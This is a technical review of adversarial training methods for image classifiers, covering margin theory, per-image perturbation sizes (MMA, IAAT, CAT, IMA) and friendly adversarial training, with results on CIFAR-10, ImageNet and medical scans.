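Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *TART*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the direction of the perturbation instead of its size. They adopt the common view that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. A perturbation then has a tangential part, which runs along the surface towards other plausible images, and a normal part, which points away from the surface. They argue that training on examples with a large normal part changes the decision boundary greatly and lowers clean accuracy.

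The true surface for photographs is unknown, so it was estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Varying one number at a time changes the reconstruction, and those changes give the directions along the surface. For attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average angle between the perturbation and the estimated surface was 74°, so about 28% of a typical perturbation's length ran along the surface.

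Their training method attacks every image in a batch at 8/255 and ranks the perturbations by the length of their tangential part. It then trains on the attacked images from the upper half of the ranking and the original images from the lower half. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy by about two percentage points without reducing accuracy under AutoAttack.

Half of the images now have an ε of zero, so the method changes the size of the perturbations as well as their direction. Leaving a random half of the batch unaltered might raise clean accuracy too. The obvious control is to reverse the rule and attack the images with the smallest tangential parts, but Yi and colleagues ran it only on artificial data, points from a hemisphere placed in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions. The original rule gave higher clean accuracy than the reversed one in every setting (96.0% against 91.7% in one of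 them), with the same number of attacked points and the same ε. Direction therefore seems to matter on the hemisphere, but it is unclear whether it matters as much for photographs, whose surface they could only estimate.

There is also a proof, but it adds little. It limits the difference between the error on clean images and the error on attacked ones to four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. Once attacked images leave the surface that clean images lie on, the distributions don't overlap, however short the step was, and the distance is 1. The limit is then 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

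Stopping at the boundary should help under either explanation, because halving a perturbation halves both its normal and tangential parts. The explanations differ on long perturbations that run along the surface, which would be harmless if only direction mattered.

### Stopping at the boundary removes the pressure

With two classes and cross-entropy loss, replacing an adversarial example deep in the wrong region with a marginal one reduces the pull on the scores by at most half. The loss changes with the correct class's score lead at a rate of $-(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The size of this rate is one half on the boundary and approaches one deep in the wrong region.

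The bigger difference is where each example pulls on the decision boundary and for how long. An image attacked at a fixed ε keeps pulling until the boundary has passed the far end of the perturbation, while a marginal example pulls the boundary only a little way. But the next time the image comes up, the search starts again and finds the new boundary, slightly further out. Over many epochs, these small shifts could add up to the same total unless something stops them.

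Images of other classes can stop marginal examples from moving the boundary. On the line with the bird at 0, the deer at 10 and the boundary at 2, the marginal examples for both photographs are at 2. The network is therefore trained on the same input with two opposite labels. It assigns each label a probability of one half, so the two examples' effects on the boundary cancel exactly. Neither photograph forces the boundary towards the other, which is how marginal examples are said to protect accuracy.

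But the boundary also stays at 2, so the bird has a quarter of the deer's margin. Attacking both at an ε of 4 would have corrected this. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) make a related objection to the method of Ding and colleagues in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that the method gives every marginal example equal weight, so it raises the average margin without putting the smallest margins first. On the line, the two margins always add up to 10, so the average is 5 wherever the boundary is.

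The method partly addresses this by setting a maximum margin, beyond which an image drops out of the objective. If the maximum were 6, the deer, with its margin of 8, would have no effect at first. Training on the bird would move the boundary out to 4, where the deer's margin falls to 6 and the deer re-enters the objective. Ding and colleagues also add a loss on the unaltered images, which would favour the bird because it has the smaller lead.

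### Lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Let $L(\delta)$ be the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score after a perturbation $\delta$. $L$ is negative when the prediction is correct and zero on the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues prove in their main theorem that gradient descent on $L(\delta^*)$, the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, increases the margin when the step size is suitable.

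Before the update, $L$ is zero at $\delta^*$ and negative for every other perturbation of the same length or shorter. The update makes $L$ negative at $\delta^*$ too, and if the step is small enough, $L$ stays negative for the others. No perturbation of that length or shorter can then change the prediction, so the margin has grown.

Xu and colleagues give the rate of growth:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\hat{x}, \theta) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\lVert \nabla_x\, \phi(\hat{x}, \theta) \rVert_q}$$

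Here $R$ is the margin, $\hat{x}$ is the nearest boundary point, $\phi$ is the score lead of the correct class (the negative of $L$), and $\theta'(t)$ is the rate at which training changes the weights. The value of $q$ is 1 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2 for the ℓ2 norm. The numerator is how fast the update raises the score lead at the boundary point, and the denominator is how steep the score lead is there. In the linear model $s = 3a + 4b - 5$ with the input $(3, 1)$, raising the constant by 0.7 raises the lead by 0.7 everywhere. The steepness is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ margin grows by 0.1, from 1.143 to 1.243.

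Training at a fixed ε lowers the highest loss within ε instead. What this does to the margin depends on which of the two is larger, as a second theorem of Ding and colleagues shows:

- If ε equals the margin, the highest loss within ε is zero and occurs on the boundary. Lowering it increases the margin itself.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, the update pushes outward a contour of the loss that lies inside the boundary. The distance to that contour is a lower bound on the margin.
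- If ε is larger than the margin, the contour lies past the boundary. Its distance is an upper bound, which can grow while the margin shrinks.

A one-dimensional example shows the danger of setting ε too large. Suppose the loss after moving an image by $\eta$ is $\eta - 2$, so the margin is 2. Training uses an ε of 5. The table compares two updates that lower the loss at $\eta = 5$ by the same amount.

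| Loss function | Loss at η = 0 | Loss at η = 2 | Loss at η = 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η − 2 (before) | −2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9η − 2 | −2 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 2.22 |
| 0.6η − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

Both updates give the same loss at 5. But $0.6\eta - 0.5$ cuts the margin from 2 to 0.83 and the unaltered image's score lead from 2 to 0.5, so the image is now much closer to being misclassified even without an attack. The loss at the old boundary point does distinguish the updates, because it falls with the good one and rises with the bad one.

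The theorem permits the updates in the table, but training may not produce them. If the slope and the constant were the network's only weights, gradient descent on this image alone would lower both. A step of 0.02 at $\eta = 5$ gives $0.9\eta - 2.02$, with a margin of 2.24. The bad update raises the constant, so something other than this image must cause the increase, such as other images in the batch that share the same weights.

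For a small ε, the theorem's "lower bound" guarantees only that the margin doesn't fall below ε. The margin can still shrink when the loss at ε falls. With an ε of 1, for example, changing the loss from $\eta - 2$ to $2\eta - 3.5$ lowers the loss at $\eta = 1$ from −1 to −1.5, but it also reduces the margin from 2 to 1.75.

Xu and colleagues took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, and computed how a single step of adversarial training at 8/255 on a batch would move the decision boundary. The boundary would move closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the step used those same images. So training with a fixed ε often shrinks margins that are already small. The researchers did not repeat the measurement with marginal examples in the batch. Some margins would probably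 still shrink, because an update that increases one image's margin can reduce another's.

### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem concerns a small step on one image with an exact search, whereas training uses an approximate search and one learning rate for a whole batch of images.

The most obvious problem is that an inexact search can miss the nearest boundary. In the earlier example with three classes, the search along the gradient sign found the boundary with the second class, at a distance of 1, and missed the nearer boundary with the third, at 0.5. Suppose training lowers the loss at the point the search found by raising the correct class's lead over the second from $2 - a - b$ to $2.2 - a - b$. The distance along the search line grows to 1.1, but the margin stays at 0.5 because the boundary with the third class has not moved.

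When Ding and colleagues trained on marginal examples without the extra loss on clean images, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was less effective at finding $\delta^*$. They added the clean loss to make it steeper again. They acknowledge that no practical search can guarantee the shortest perturbation, and rely on their measured margins as evidence that the method works anyway.

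The proof also requires $\delta^*$ to be unique. If two boundary points are equally near, lowering the loss at one leaves the other where it was, and the margin doesn't grow. This could matter more as training proceeds, since pushing back the nearest part of the boundary tends to make it as distant as the next nearest part.

A larger average margin doesn't always mean higher robust accuracy, which is the share of images whose margin exceeds a stated ε. If two images each have a margin of 9/255 and training changes these to 7/255 and 15/255, the average rises to 11/255 while robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 100% to 50%. The theorem also applies only to training images. In the network of Yang and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so a margin gained in training may not carry over to new images.

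## Fitting the perturbation size to each training image

Between 2018 and 2020, four research groups replaced the single ε of adversarial training with a separate perturbation size for each training image. All four methods store one extra number per image and update it as the decision boundary moves during training. They differ in how they find that number and in how they train on an image once an attack has reached the boundary.

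### Searching for the boundary

The earliest of the four is max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues published in 2018. It enlarges the margin of each correctly classified image up to a threshold, $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_{\theta} \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} J_\theta(x_j, y_j) \Big\}$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of images the network currently classifies correctly, $S^-$ is the set it gets wrong, $d_\theta$ is the margin, $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ is a weight. The first sum is a hinge, so with a $d_{\max}$ of 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 adds 7/255 and an image with a margin of 12/255 or more adds nothing.

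The program enlarges a margin by lowering the cross-entropy loss at the shortest successful perturbation, which the theorem in the previous section justifies. To find that perturbation, it takes these steps for each image:

1. It looks up the length at which the search for this image ended in the previous epoch.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD with that length as the limit, and keeps only the direction of the result.
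3. If the altered image is now misclassified, the boundary lies somewhere between it and the original, and the program bisects that stretch. If the prediction is still correct, it bisects the stretch further out, up to a length of $1.05\,d_{\max}$.
4. After ten halvings, it stores the new length for the next epoch.

The bisection searches for the zero of the smooth loss, where the correct class has a probability of one half. Suppose $d_{\max}$ is 32/255, the stored length is 5/255 and PGD fails at that length. The program then bisects between 5/255 and 33.6/255, and ten halvings locate the crossing to within about 0.03/255. That precision applies only along the direction PGD found, which may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary.

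At each training step, the program first classifies the unaltered batch, and only the correctly classified images go through this search. A misclassified image contributes its clean cross-entropy loss at full weight. A correctly classified image contributes its clean loss at a weight of one third and, if the search ended at a length below $d_{\max}$, also the loss on its marginal example at a weight of two thirds.

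Ding and colleagues added the clean loss on correctly classified images to keep the loss steep enough for PGD. Without this term, a network trained with a $d_{\max}$ of 32/255 had a robust accuracy of 53.70% at 8/255 when PGD attacked it directly, and 46.31% when they also tried adversarial images made for other networks. Images made for other networks should add little to a direct attack that works well, so the gap of 7.39 points suggests that PGD was missing adversarial examples. With the clean term, the gap was 3.02 points. They tried three weightings in early experiments and kept the one that worked best.

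With more weight on clean images, clean accuracy fell from 86.11% to 84.36%, although the change might be expected to raise it. Average robust accuracy, over eight perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 32/255, rose from 21.14% to 22.51%. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that a steeper loss lets PGD find stronger examples during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. A second pair of networks, trained from different random starting weights, changed in the same directions.

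### Adjusting ε by trial and error

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), which Balaji and colleagues introduced in 2019, never locates the boundary. It only checks whether PGD succeeds at a given size. Roughly, an image's ε rises by a fixed amount γ if the attack fails and falls by γ if it succeeds. The algorithm tries the larger size first:

- If PGD fails at ε + γ, the proposed new size is ε + γ.
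- If PGD succeeds at ε + γ but fails at ε, the proposal is to keep ε.
- If PGD succeeds at both, the proposal is ε − γ.

The program then moves the stored ε only a tenth of the way to the proposal. On CIFAR-10, γ was 1.9/255, so an image's ε could change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. Lowering an image's ε from 8/255 to 1/255 would take 37 of the 200 epochs for which Balaji and colleagues trained their ResNet-18.

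The stored ε stops changing when PGD fails at ε and succeeds at ε + γ. If the boundary were fixed, ε would therefore settle less than 1.9/255 short of it, as far as PGD could tell, and the training example would be just inside it. But the boundary moves throughout training, and the smoothing makes ε lag behind it. If an image's margin shrinks quickly, the attack will push the image past the boundary for some epochs. Images that the network misclassifies go into training unaltered, as in MMA training.

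An untrained network's predictions are random, so almost any attack on it succeeds and every ε would shrink at once. Balaji and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up in which every image has the same ε. For the ResNet-18, they used an ε of 8/255 for the first five epochs.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), short for customized adversarial training, uses a simpler rule. Every image starts with an ε of zero, and PGD attacks it at ε + 0.005 (about 1.3/255 more). If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger ε, up to a maximum of 8/255. If it succeeds, ε stays the same and the network trains on the successful example, which is past the boundary. Unlike IAAT's ε, CAT's can never fall, even if the boundary later moves closer to the image. Cheng and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe IAAT as CAT without its second component, a change to the labels.

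The method softens the label in proportion to ε. On the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each a probability of one half, so it seems wrong to train it towards 100% for the correct class. At an ε of 8/255, the target for the correct class is about 72% on average, and the rest is divided among the other classes in random shares.

The rule doesn't follow from the argument, though, because it softens the label according to how far the attack moved the image, whereas the argument concerns how close the image ended up to the boundary. An image with a margin of 1/255 keeps an ε near 1/255, so its target for the correct class is still about 96% when the attack reaches the boundary. An image that is still classified correctly after the attack at 8/255 gets the softest label, although its altered copy may be far from the boundary.

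### Growing every margin from the same small size

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that the best training examples are those just about to cross the decision boundary, because more noise would lower clean accuracy and less might not improve robustness.

Every image starts with the same small margin estimate, equal to the largest allowed perturbation divided by the number of epochs. The program runs 20 steps of PGD within the current estimate and checks the prediction after each step. If every prediction is correct, the image contributes only its clean loss in that epoch, and its estimate grows by one increment. If a step changes the prediction, the program bisects the segment between that step and the one before to find where it crosses the boundary. It trains on the point it finds, which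 is on the boundary to within the accuracy of the bisection. The new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the distance from the image to that point.

MMA training bisects along a straight line from the original image, while IMA training bisects between two neighbouring PGD steps, so its path to the boundary can curve.

The case for IMA training also includes an argument that the process settles into an equilibrium. Take a point on the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, and suppose that it serves as a marginal example for an image of each class. The two losses at that point add up to

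$$-\log P_i - \log P_j \;\ge\; -2 \log \frac{P_i + P_j}{2}$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the two classes. The two sides are equal only if $P_i = P_j$, which already holds on the boundary. For a given total $P_i + P_j$, any change that broke the tie would raise the combined loss, so the marginal examples hold the boundary in place. The condition is that the marginal examples of the two classes have the same distribution over the boundary between them. The argument assumes this condition and doesn't show that training brings it about.

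Even where the condition holds, the margins can be very unequal, as in the earlier example with a bird at 0, a deer at 10 and the boundary at 2.

The gradual growth does more to fix this than the equilibrium does. When both estimates have grown to 2, the attack on the bird reaches the boundary, but the attack on the deer gets only as far as 8 and produces no marginal example. At this stage, training on the bird's marginal example moves the boundary away from the bird, and nothing moves it back. If training moves the boundary as fast as the estimates grow, the two attacks meet at 5, halfway between the photographs. MMA training has no such stage because its search covers the full range up to $1.05\,d_{\max}$ from the first epoch. If $d_{\max}$ is large enough, the search finds both marginal examples at 2 immediately.

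### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues tested their networks more thoroughly than was usual at the time. For each test image and perturbation size, they ran ten PGD attacks of 100 steps on the network itself and then tried 310 adversarial images made for the other 31 networks in the comparison. They counted an image as robust only if all 320 attempts failed. The table gives some of the ℓ∞ results. They downloaded the TRADES network from its developers.

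| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, ε = 12/255 | 77.86% | 63.88% | 48.22% | 18.67% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
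| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA training and PGD training at the usual ε show no clear difference in robustness at 8/255. The MMA network with a $d_{\max}$ of 32/255 is 0.71 points ahead, but a second network trained with the same settings and different starting weights fell behind PGD, at 45.95%. The gain at 16/255 is more solid, since the second network also beat PGD there, with 18.24% against 12.33%. MMA training seems to compare best with PGD training at 12/255, which has similar robustness at 16/255 and is about a point better at 8/255, but has 6.5 points lower clean accuracy.

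The TRADES network has about the same clean accuracy as the MMA network with the largest $d_{\max}$, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is almost six points higher. MMA training does better only at larger perturbation sizes. Ding and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could be combined, which is plausible because TRADES changes the loss and MMA changes the perturbation size.

MMA training is clearly less sensitive to a badly chosen setting than PGD training. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by about four points, while raising the ε of PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16. A network can't become robust at 32/255 on these images, and with MMA training most images keep the smaller margins they can reach.

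MMA training left 20.4% of training images with ℓ2 margins below 0.05, compared with 37.8% for PGD training at an ε of 2.5. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training "gives up" on hard images. But most of these tiny margins may belong to misclassified images, which count towards both shares. On 1,000 test images, the PGD network had an error rate of 34.8% and the MMA network 18.8%. An ε of 2.5 is also far too large for these photographs. A well-chosen single ε did about as well as MMA training's separate one for every image. On the same test images, PGD training at an ε of 1.0 gave 83.8% clean accuracy and a median distance to the boundary of 0.91, while MMA training with a $d_{\max}$ of 2.0 gave 84.2% and 0.92.

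On MNIST, a single ε shared by all images worked as well as per-image sizes, provided it was raised gradually. PGD training at a fixed ℓ∞ ε of 0.45 failed, with 11.35% accuracy. When Ding and colleagues raised the shared ε gradually to 0.45, robust accuracy at 0.4 was 87.28%, slightly above the 85.24% of MMA training, and clean accuracy was nearly equal. They suspect that the digits are easy enough for a shared schedule to suffice.

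IAAT gave a larger improvement in clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues used it to raise a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with 1,000 steps fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. Training with a smaller ε would also trade robustness for clean accuracy, so they trained more networks with ε fixed at each multiple of 1/255 up to 8/255. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these fixed sizes. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that fitting ε to each image works better than lowering it for every image.

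With a wide ResNet, accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% on clean images and from 44.84% to 46.54% under PGD. (Another table in the same paper lists the IAAT network's clean accuracy as 90.67%.) One warning sign, however, is that accuracy fell from 62.77% to 58.20% under attacks made for a separately trained copy of each network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90%, but its robust accuracy fell from 19.91% to 17.11%.

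The average ε in IAAT settled at around 11/255, well above the usual 8/255, but the ResNet-18 trained this way was slightly less robust at 8/255 than the one trained with a fixed ε. As with average margins, a large ε for some images doesn't make up for a small ε for others.

The warm-up is short but has a large effect on the final network. Without those five epochs, the ResNet-18 reached 89.62% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 38.08% under PGD. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, leaving out a ten-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 68.80% to 75.48% and cut robust accuracy from 24.36% to 13.71%. The final perturbation sizes seem to depend on where they start, because a short warm-up should hardly affect the network if each ε converged to a value that suited its image. An image with a small ε gets little robustness training, so its margin stays small and attacks at any larger size keep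 succeeding.

In the IMA paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, which used the ℓ2 norm, IMA training had a small lead over MMA training. Clean accuracy was 88.22% for IMA and 88.02% for MMA, and robust accuracy at perturbation size 1.0 was 39.80% and 37.80%. The result depends on MMA's $d_{\max}$, which was 1.0. With a $d_{\max}$ of 2.0, MMA's clean accuracy was 84.22%, four points below IMA's, and its robust accuracy at size 1.0 was 46.11%, about six points above. Raising IMA's maximum perturbation size from 1.0 to 3.0 changed its clean accuracy by little more than a point. This makes IMA easy to tune, but the setting gives little control over how much robustness the network gains.

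Customized adversarial training produced by far the highest figures. Cheng and colleagues reported that a wide ResNet reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under PGD-20 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 61.88% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the score lead instead of the cross-entropy loss. Both attacks were limited to the same perturbation size, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 11.5% of the test images. Adding a score-lead term to the training loss narrowed the gap to 1.5 points, with 73.16% under PGD and 71.67% under Carlini-Wagner. The smaller gap may reflect real robustness, or only that training had adapted to both attacks.

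Their experiment with the separate components is more informative. On a VGG-16, an older type of image network, neither the adaptive ε nor the softened labels alone raised robust accuracy much above that of ordinary adversarial training, but the combination did. Together with the results for MMA and IAAT, this suggests that fitting ε to the image mainly helps clean accuracy.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs, and networks for it usually distinguish 1,000 classes. Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT there with PGD training at a fixed ε of 16/255. The figures for a ResNet-50 are:

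| Perturbation size | Fixed ε = 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 had 75.80% clean accuracy, so IAAT recovered nearly half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Under small perturbations, it was also more accurate than the network trained with a fixed perturbation size. But at 16/255, the size used to train that network, IAAT's accuracy was 13 points lower, a drop of more than a third. Two larger networks showed the same pattern.

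A network trained at a fixed 8/255 might well have similar strengths and weaknesses. Balaji and colleagues tested smaller fixed sizes on CIFAR but used only 16/255 as the baseline on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results can't separate the benefit of fitting ε to each image from the benefit of a smaller ε overall. The ImageNet attacks were also easier to resist than those on CIFAR-10, because each had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random. At 4/255, the attack lowered the fixed-ε network's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

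### Medical images

IMA training was mainly applied to medical scans, where data are scarce and an error could harm a patient. One task was to recognize COVID-19 in lung CT images, using 2,482 images from hospitals in São Paulo, 400 of them reserved for testing. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified 95.75% of the clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 9.98% under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1.

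IMA training gave 91.25% accuracy on clean images and 83.25% at a limit of 5, compared with 89.00% and 80.00% for MMA training. Adversarial training at a fixed size of 10, with equal weight on clean and attacked images, did slightly better than either, with 93.50% and 83.50%. The size of 10 was a reasoned choice, since it lies just below most of the margins that IMA training had estimated. With a fixed size of 20, accuracy at a limit of 5 was only 21.50%. Per-image margins may therefore be useful even to someone who trains with a single ε, because they show how large it can safely be.

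The scans also showed errors in MMA's margin estimates. About a sixth of its estimates for the training images were above 30, yet the network classified no test image correctly at a perturbation limit of 30. Margins can differ between training and test images, but a gap this large suggests that MMA's search often missed the nearest boundary. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* acknowledges that some of its own estimates are also too high, though less so.

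The other medical task was segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an organ. The network does not predict a single class for the image, so there is no decision boundary in the usual sense. IMA training instead uses the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the marked region and the true one and is 100% if they match exactly. A segmentation counts as correct if its Dice score is above 60% and as wrong otherwise. Images that score exactly 60% serve as the boundary, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

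The paper contains two conflicting sets of segmentation results. The table shows average Dice scores for heart scans, on clean images and under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 15.

| Training method | Clean, set A | Clean, set B | Attacked, set A | Attacked, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.01% | 79.61% | 2.17% | 1.63% |
| Adversarial, fixed size 15 | 72.15% | 72.08% | 53.36% | 51.89% |
| IMA | 75.43% | 89.68% | 55.79% | 71.96% |

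The ordinary and fixed-size networks each score nearly the same in set A as in set B, but the clean accuracy of IMA training differs by 14 points. In set A, IMA training has somewhat lower clean accuracy than ordinary training and is slightly more robust than fixed-size training. In set B, it beats ordinary training by ten points on clean images. The prostate scans show the same reversal, with IMA's clean score rising from 66.80% in set A to 82.40% in set B while the ordinary network stays at about 74%.

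The higher scores are attributed to marginal examples reducing overfitting when there are few training images. That could be true, since the heart dataset has only 16 three-dimensional scans for training, but the same explanation would apply to set A, where clean accuracy fell. The heart results also come from only three test scans and the prostate results from five, so neither set is firm evidence that marginal examples improve clean accuracy. In both sets, IMA training was more robust than the fixed size of 15 on the heart scans, by about 2 points in one and 20 in the other.

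## Stopping the attack at the boundary

Training can also produce marginal examples without a separate perturbation size for each image. Ordinary PGD runs all its steps whatever the network predicts. If the program instead checks the prediction before every step and stops soon after the network's first mistake, the example ends up just past the boundary. Every image has the same limit ε, and the program stores nothing between epochs.

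### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 as friendly adversarial training. A friendly example, as defined earlier, is the lowest-loss image within ε that the network misclassifies by at least $\rho$:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad L(x', y) - \min_{k} L(x', k) \ge \rho$$

Here $k$ runs over all the classes. The program trains on $\tilde{x}$ with the original label.

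It approximates this minimum with early-stopped PGD, written PGD-K-τ. $K$ is the maximum number of steps, and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after the first wrong prediction. For each image, the program repeats the following until it has taken $K$ steps:

1. It classifies the current version of the image.
2. If the prediction is wrong and no extra steps remain, it stops and returns that version.
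3. If the prediction is wrong but extra steps remain, it uses one up.
4. It takes a PGD step.

With τ = 0, the attack stops at the first wrong prediction. With τ = $K$, it never stops early and is the same as ordinary PGD-K.

In the earlier linear model, with $s = 3a + 4b - 5$, the input $(3, 1)$ has an ℓ∞ margin of 1.143. With a step size of 0.25, a limit of 2 and $K = 10$, each step lowers the score lead by 1.75, so the lead falls from 8 to 1 after four steps and to −0.75 after five. With τ = 0, the attack returns the point reached after the fifth step, where the loss is 1.14. With τ = 1, it takes one more step, which brings the lead to −2.5 and the loss to 2.58. Ordinary PGD continues to the limit, where the lead is −6 and the loss is 6.00.

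Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to $\rho$, but the step size is a distance between images and $\rho$ is a difference in loss. In the example, one extra step adds 1.75 to the wrong class's lead. If the weights and the constant were multiplied by 10, the same step would add 17.5. A fixed τ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed $\rho$.

Even with τ = 0, the attack can overshoot by almost a full step. The usual step in these experiments was 0.007, or about 1.8/255, so the cat photograph with a margin of 1/255 would end up about 0.8/255 past the boundary. MMA and IMA training remove this overshoot by bisection, which friendly training doesn't use.

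### A bound on adversarial risk

The theoretical case for friendly training is a bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that a random image has at least one misclassified version within ε:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(X, Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(X', Y)\big]$$

If an image $X$ has misclassified versions, $L^*$ is $\rho$ plus the lowest loss among them. If it has none, $L^*$ is the highest loss within ε. The loss must be at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, which holds for cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms.

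An image with any misclassified version counts as 1 towards the risk. Even the lowest loss among its misclassified versions is at least 1, so $L^*$ is at least as large as the image's contribution to the risk. The highest loss is too, but it gives a looser bound. If the losses of the misclassified versions range from 1.1 to 6, a value slightly above 1.1 is enough for the bound, which makes it tighter than one based on the worst case. The bound holds without the clean loss, because the second term alone is at least as large as the risk.

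So a training method can control the risk without using the worst mistake, provided it finds a mistake whenever one exists. Neither early-stopped PGD nor ordinary PGD can guarantee that. When either misses an adversarial example, the program trains on a correctly classified image whose loss may be far below 1, although the image still counts as 1 towards the risk.

A tighter bound also isn't necessarily a better training objective. The tightest bound would assign 1 to every image with a misclassified version and 0 to the rest, and its gradient would be useless for training. The theorem doesn't show that friendly training improves clean accuracy or that robustness on training images carries over to new ones, so those claims need experimental evidence.

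### Accuracy with more or fewer extra steps

Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and $K$ = 10, five times each for every τ from 0 to 10. As τ increased, clean accuracy fell. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose at first, then levelled off at a τ of about 2. They concluded that τ doesn't need to be higher than 3.

Clean accuracy kept falling after robustness had stopped improving, which is good evidence that the last steps of an ordinary attack can be harmful. But the same experiment is also evidence against stopping exactly at the first mistake (τ = 0), because networks trained this way had lower robust accuracy, though their clean accuracy was the highest. In a separate set of runs, raising τ from 0 to 1 improved robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy.

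For their main results, they started with τ = 0 and raised it by one at chosen epochs. They also added early stopping to TRADES and to MART, a method that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. The table shows results for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, tested against perturbations of up to about 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
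| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| Friendly MART, ε = 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| Friendly MART, ε = 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

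The attack settings differ slightly between the three groups, so results should be compared only within each group. At 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points and changed accuracy under PGD-20 by less than one point. The largest drop in accuracy was 1.4 points, for MART under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The most impressive comparison is between PGD and friendly training at 16/255, which have nearly the same clean accuracy but differ by 4.1 points under PGD-20. It is also one of the least reliable, because the PGD figures come from an earlier paper and the result can depend heavily on when training ends. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images often falls if adversarial training goes on too long. Its remedy is to end training early, which is also called early stopping but is unrelated to the length of an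 attack. With that remedy, plain PGD training performed as well as TRADES.

The effect can be larger than any difference within a group in the table. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 52.64% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best epoch and 45.06% at the end of training.

### A weaker attack or a gradual one

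Early stopping may simply train the network against a weaker attack. That would raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, as happened with τ = 0. A direct test would compare friendly training with ordinary training at several smaller values of ε, as Balaji and colleagues did for IAAT.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues instead tried larger values of ε, from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.15 (about 38/255). Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 failed above about 0.06, while friendly training still worked. This makes sense because a larger ε lets ordinary PGD push every image further, whereas early-stopped PGD goes further only on images it could not push past the boundary with a smaller ε. With τ = 3, though, friendly training also deteriorated above 0.09.

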